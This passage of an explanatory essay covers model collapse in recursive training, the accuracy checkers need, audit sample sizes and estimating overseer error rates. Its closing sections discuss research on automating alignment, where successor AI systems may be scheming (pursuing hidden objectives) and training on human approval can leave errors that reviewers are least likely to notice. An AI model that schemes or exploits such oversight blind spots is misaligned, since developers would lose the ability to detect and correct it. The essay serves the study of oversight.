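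If developers keep every label, the n-th model trains on n equal batches. The first n − 1 batches alone would give the previous model's weights, and the newest batch alone would give those same weights plus a fresh error. Averaging all n batches keeps the previous weights and adds the fresh error divided by n. Its variance is therefore divided by n², and the total is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

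The error never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64V, however many rounds follow. More data explains only part of the improvement, because if developers replace the old labels with ever larger sets of generated ones, the error grows more slowly but still without limit.

| Rounds | Replace old labels | Replace with growing sets | Keep all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × V | 1 × V | 1 × V |
| 10 | 10 × V | 2.9 × V | 1.55 × V |
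| 100 | 100 × V | 5.2 × V | 1.63 × V |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast in neural networks. They trained small language models from scratch on children's stories, then trained each new model on stories generated by its predecessor. Test loss rose in every configuration when the new stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. For image models trained on photographs of faces, keeping the earlier data only slowed the decline in quality, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

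Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse by comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the regression model does badly even when developers keep all the data. After 100 rounds, it has 100 times as many labels as the first model, but its error is more than 160 times what it would be if all those labels came from the original source.

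The limit also depends on the noise being random. Suppose every round's labels add the same mistake, always in the same direction. Keeping the data from earlier rounds divides round n's new mistake by n, but the mistakes don't cancel, so they add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The total reaches 2.9 times the original mistake after ten rounds and 5.2 times after 100, and it has no upper limit. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists limited samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training as sources of error. Either of the last two could produce consistent errors like these.

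Old labels also become less useful as the questions get harder. Labels for two-digit multiplication help keep the model accurate on two-digit problems, but they don't directly correct its answers to longer ones.

### Adding fresh labels every round

Developers could instead obtain some new labels from the original source in each round. In the regression example, let α be the share of labels that are new, with the rest coming from the previous model. If both kinds cover the same mix of questions, each round multiplies the inherited error in the weights by 1 − α. The squared error then settles at V / (1 − (1 − α)²), where V is the squared error that each round adds.

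If a consistent mistake adds an extra error b to the model's labels in every round, the total error settles at b × (1 − α)/α.

| Fresh labels | Squared error from random noise | Consistent mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 × V | 99 × b |
| 10% | 5.3 × V | 9 × b |
| 50% | 1.3 × V | 1 × b |
| 90% | 1.01 × V | 0.11 × b |

This may explain why recent papers seem to disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) emphasises that even 1% makes a qualitative difference, and in this example 1% does stop the error from growing forever. But the error may settle at a level too high for the output to be useful. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. In an example from *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors accumulated with 10% fresh data in each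 round, while the output remained stable with 90%.

Amplification raises the requirement further. In the earlier recursion, the share of wrong labels after a round is a + g × e, where g is the error gain. Suppose an expert checks a random share c of the labels and corrects every mistake she finds, and the student reproduces the error rate that remains. The gain falls to (1 − c) × g, which is below 1 only if

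c > 1 − 1/g

The expert has to check more than 17% of the labels if the gain is 1.2, more than half if it is 2, and more than 90% if it is 10. Checking at random is therefore practical only if the gain is close to 1. Otherwise developers need a cheaper checker, or a way to direct the expert to the labels most likely to be wrong.

### How good does a checker have to be?

A checker who only accepts or rejects answers can be much less accurate than an expert who writes them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a threshold for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct label, and ψ the chance that the checker keeps a wrong one. After filtering, correct labels outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p) × φ is greater than p × ψ, which is the same as

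p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

In their idealised setting, with unlimited data and a linear student, the student is always right if the share of wrong labels in the original data is below this threshold, and always wrong if it is above. Without checking, the threshold is 50%. With a checker who keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, it rises to 75%, so the student could learn the right rule even if nearly three quarters of the original labels were wrong.

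The checker has to meet this condition on each kind of question. Suppose a checker reviewing labels for faulty divisions keeps 90% of the incorrect "valid" labels and 60% of the correct "invalid" ones. Her threshold for faulty divisions is 40%. The overseer from the earlier example mislabels 70% of them, so 78% of the labels she keeps are wrong.

Feng and colleagues tested noisy checkers on a numerical task. A transformer trained on 200,000 examples had to predict the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for about 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices, but the model couldn't pick it out. Without a checker, a new model trained on 10 million of its answers did worse than the original, but with a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

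Checkers that kept every good answer and some bad ones produced results in between. The new model matched the original at a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to letting through roughly 54% of bad answers. Since about 80% of the original model's answers were bad, the two-answer theory would have allowed the checker to let through at most 25% of them. More bad answers could probably get through on this task because wrong numerical answers can differ from one another, and because matching the original model is a lower standard than perfect accuracy.

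A more capable model isn't always a better checker. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news articles, then compared ways of selecting its best summaries for further training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but selecting the Llama-2 summaries that were most predictable to Llama-3 worked no better than choosing at random. Letting Llama-2 select from its own summaries worked better. They suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from and also gained from seeing new articles. They recommend measuring φ and ψ before training instead of assuming that a stronger model will select well.

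### Many rounds with the same checker

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended this work to repeated rounds. Their checker has an approximate belief about the correct rule and accepts any answer close enough to that belief's prediction. They proved that, in linear regression with enough accepted data, the model moves towards the checker's belief in every round and eventually reaches it.

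A biased checker can help at first and do harm later. Suppose the correct value is 0, the model's estimate is 10, and the checker's is −2. If each round halves the distance between the two estimates, the model's goes from 10 to 4, 1 and −0.5. Its error is 0.5 after three rounds, but further rounds move the estimate towards −2, and the error rises towards 2. A stricter checker would move the estimate towards the same value in fewer rounds.

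In a 60-round simulation with a biased checker, the model ended up at the checker's belief instead of the truth. Yi and colleagues also trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own images that a checker rated most realistic. The model reached a score of 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real images. The strongest checker had learned from those 60,000 images, so much of the improvement came from information it passed on. With weaker checkers, the model stopped improving early or got worse.

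In a test on news summaries, a small language model improved over several rounds and then levelled off. The checker compared each summary with one written by a person. Very hard tasks have no such reference, and if the overseer acts as the checker, the model's answers can at best match her beliefs.

### Estimating the error gain from an audit

Developers can check whether errors are growing by having an expert audit a random sample of answers each round. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n answers is (1 − e)^n. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. An audit of 300 answers that finds no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%.

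Detecting growth takes far more work. To tell a rate of e₁ in one round from e₂ in the next, the number of answers to audit in each round is about

7.84 × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] / (e₂ − e₁)²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For error rates of 1% in the first round and 2% in the second, the formula gives a sample of about 2,300 answers per round. Such audits would find about 23 errors in the first round and 46 in the second, and the true ratio of the error rates could still be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.3. This ratio can overstate the error gain because the second round can include new mistakes. The gain is 2 if there are no new mistakes, but 1.2 if they account for 0.8 of the 2 percentage points.

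Developers can measure the gain more efficiently by planting errors than by auditing ordinary answers. In the earlier example with ten sub-answers, the gain was 0.9 if 9% of wrong sub-answers changed the final answer, and 1.2 if 12% did. Starting from an error rate of 1%, with 1% new mistakes per round, the error rate after one round would be 1.9% with the lower gain and 2.2% with the higher one. Developers would need to audit about 17,000 answers to tell which rate was correct. Instead, they could insert about 800 wrong sub-answers and count how often the final answer changes. This takes fewer answers because every planted error provides evidence, whereas most answers checked in an audit are correct. The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, or the measured gain will be misleading.

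Audits can also miss errors. An auditor who recognises only half of all wrong answers needs 600 clean answers, not 300, to show that the error rate is below 1%. If she thinks faulty divisions are valid, no number of clean audits can show how common those divisions are.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

Disagreements between overseers contain some information about their error rates even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose three overseers judge the same proof steps, err independently, and are equally likely to err on valid and invalid steps. Two overseers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If A₁₂ is the share of steps on which the first two agree, then

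2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and the three together determine all three error rates, as long as each overseer does better than chance:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

For example, suppose the first overseer agrees with each of the others on 74% of steps, and the others agree with each other on 68%. The formula gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and her error rate is 10%. The others each err 20% of the time.

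Dawid and Skene's more general method, published in 1979, estimates a separate transition matrix for each overseer, so it can also handle overseers who are lenient or strict. The method starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each overseer's matrix. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to overseers who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

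The basic method assumes that overseers err independently given the correct answer. Suppose instead that all three accept the same faulty step on 10% of questions, and err independently 10% of the time on the rest. Each is then wrong on 19% of questions. But any two agree on 83.8% of questions, and because higher agreement lowers the formula's estimate, it puts each overseer's error rate at 8.9%.

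The estimate for individual answers is even further off. If the two labels are equally common, the method would estimate a 0.1% chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong, when the true figure is 13%. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot would lower the estimate further. Because language models share so many mistakes, low disagreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

An expert who recognises the faulty steps needs to check only 30 unanimous verdicts to have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. Developers who rely on agreement should therefore include some undisputed answers in their audits.

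### When experts cannot supply the answer

For some tasks, even experts cannot reliably tell which answers are correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers the plan to have AI agents do the research that makes future AI systems safe. In each generation, agents and human researchers gather evidence about the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk appears low, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

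Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Much of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a weak, safe model reveals about a stronger one. Training agents on human approval would teach them to repeat the reviewers' mistakes, and the remaining errors would tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

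Combining the evidence is another task of this kind. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are misleading when it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, some of which may be hard to identify.

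Other sciences often correct such mistakes through later experiments. In this plan, the experiment that reveals a mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that agents have to perform these tasks reliably the first time. They doubt that iterated amplification, in its current form, can provide the necessary training signal, because it assumes that a person can judge each subquestion correctly and that combining the answers is straightforward. In these tasks, some subquestions would still be hard to judge, and the answers would be probabilities with correlated errors. Splitting the problem could still help if the subquestions were easier to judge than the whole.

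One reply is that people will discount evidence they don't trust. In the LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a commenter predicted that researchers would treat millions of AI-written papers like thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity, not false confidence. This is plausible, but researchers might not discount the papers enough. If papers behave like the correlated votes discussed earlier, a million with a correlation of 0.1% provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones, but with a correlation of 10% they provide only as much as ten. In that case, researchers who applied a thousandfold discount could still be far too confident.

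Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had made a stronger case for optimism a few months earlier in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that people need only a model that they can trust to do alignment research as well as they do, and don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Experts should be able to understand such a model's work, because it would be in their own field and at roughly their own level. Much of that work also has measurable results, such as how much of the performance gap a student recovers when a weak teacher trains it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith similarly expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as they evaluate ordinary science.

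Leike's reply is most convincing for the early rounds, when experts can still audit the work and measure the error rate. It is weaker for later rounds and for judgements that have no agreed measure. Leike reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing much of its 2025 research on overseeing them. A reader also objected that every part of research involves such judgements, including how to structure code and which results to plot, so reviewers can't check them separately.

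Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test oversight on problems whose answers can be checked. Non-experts could oversee tasks that an expert can mark, or agents could work on research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended. Developers could then measure how many errors get past the overseer and whether that number rises with each round. They would still have to judge whether those error rates apply to questions that no expert can answer.
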